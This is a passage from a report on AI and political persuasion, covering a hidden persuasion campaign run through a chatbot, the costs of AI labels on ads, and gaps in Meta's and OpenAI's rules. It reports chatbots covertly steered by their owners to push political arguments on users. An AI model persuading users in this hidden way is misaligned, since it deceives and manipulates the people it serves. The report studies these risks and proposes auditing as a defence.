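Timing explains part of the gap between the two methods. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many users had heard the hidden arguments weeks before being measured. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the hidden campaign's effect was 0.099 standard deviations, still less than a third of the open conversation's.

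Users of the persuasive chatbot were more likely to call it biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. An owner who made it push harder would risk losing more users.

Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change and paid people to use the chatbot often, so a hidden campaign about a well-known candidate might have less effect. A determined company could have a larger effect by training the model to persuade instead of only changing its instructions. Opportunities to persuade voters may also grow as people use chatbots more, but in late September 2026 only about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting.

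### What an AI label costs the sponsor

Labels are the main alternative to restricting tools, and several experiments suggest that they hurt the sponsors who use them. In 2024, New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed about 1,000 people ads for fictional candidates. According to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*, people trusted a candidate less when the ad carried an AI label, and labelled attack ads backfired on the attacker. Scott Brennen, who led the study, discussed it in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). The damage was mostly within the candidate's own party.

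When the consultants' foundation added AI disclaimers to real and synthetic videos, viewers became more distrustful in both cases, even though the disclaimers on the real videos were wrong, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. Viewers often missed small disclaimers, while large ones reduced trust more. Consultants have an interest in lighter disclosure rules, but the university experiment supports the same conclusion.

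Labelling a message as AI-generated does not necessarily make its argument less convincing. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), about 1,600 Americans read AI-written messages on public policy. Nearly 95% of those who saw an AI label believed it, but the messages persuaded them as much as unlabelled ones persuaded others. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that a label made a news article about a policy seem less accurate but had few wider effects. Both results could hold if people can accept an argument and still think less of whoever used AI to make it.

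Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, gave 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain descriptions of campaign contacts. Participants found contact from an AI chatbot less acceptable than contact from a person, and trusted the organisation behind it less. The study did not test how people respond to a real conversation with a chatbot.

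Disclosing AI use therefore hurts a sponsor every time, while hiding it hurts only if someone finds out. If a label does damage that would cost a campaign $20,000 to repair, and regulators catch one undisclosed AI ad in ten, hiding AI use is cheaper on average unless the penalty exceeds $200,000. Public disapproval may not make up for a smaller penalty. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), people who read about deceptive uses of AI disapproved of them, but their support for the party involved did not fall.

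Consultants mostly say that disclosure is the right thing to do. AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026) surveyed 213 AAPC members in March. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports that 68% of Republican consultants thought an ad made entirely with AI would be ethical if the campaign disclosed it, and 20% thought so if it did not. Among Democratic consultants, the figures were 56% and 11%. But most of the AI ads that researchers identified in 2026 had no label, so consultants' stated ethics may be a poor guide to what campaigns do when disclosure would lose them votes.

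### Whether the rules cover persuasive chatbots

The largest measured effects come from open conversations with AI, and restrictions on ad tools do not cover these. The table shows how two existing rules apply to the treatments in these experiments.

| What people experienced | Measured effect | Meta's 2023 bar | OpenAI's campaign rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks of political ads | None detectable | Covers only ads made with Meta's tools | Covers ads that a campaign makes at scale |
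| One untailored AI-written message | About 6 points of agreement, at once | Covers it only if Meta's tool wrote the ad | May allow a single message |
| Open conversation about a policy | About 13 points at once, 2 after five to ten months | Does not apply | Forbids public-facing campaign chatbots |
| Hidden argument by a chatbot's owner | About 1 point of support after eight weeks | Does not apply | Does not apply, because no customer is involved |

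OpenAI's rule covers conversation but applies only to people who use OpenAI's models. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. This made a small open model, of a kind that can run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as a much larger OpenAI model from August 2024. A campaign that a leading AI company turns away could build something similar with modest skill.

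Many campaign chatbots would be open about trying to persuade voters, as Dean.Bot was. The danger is false claims and hidden sponsors, and a rule about those would apply to both chatbots and ads. Rules about customers can't help when a chatbot's owner hides its purpose. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders regularly ask chatbots the same questions and check whether the answers become more political.
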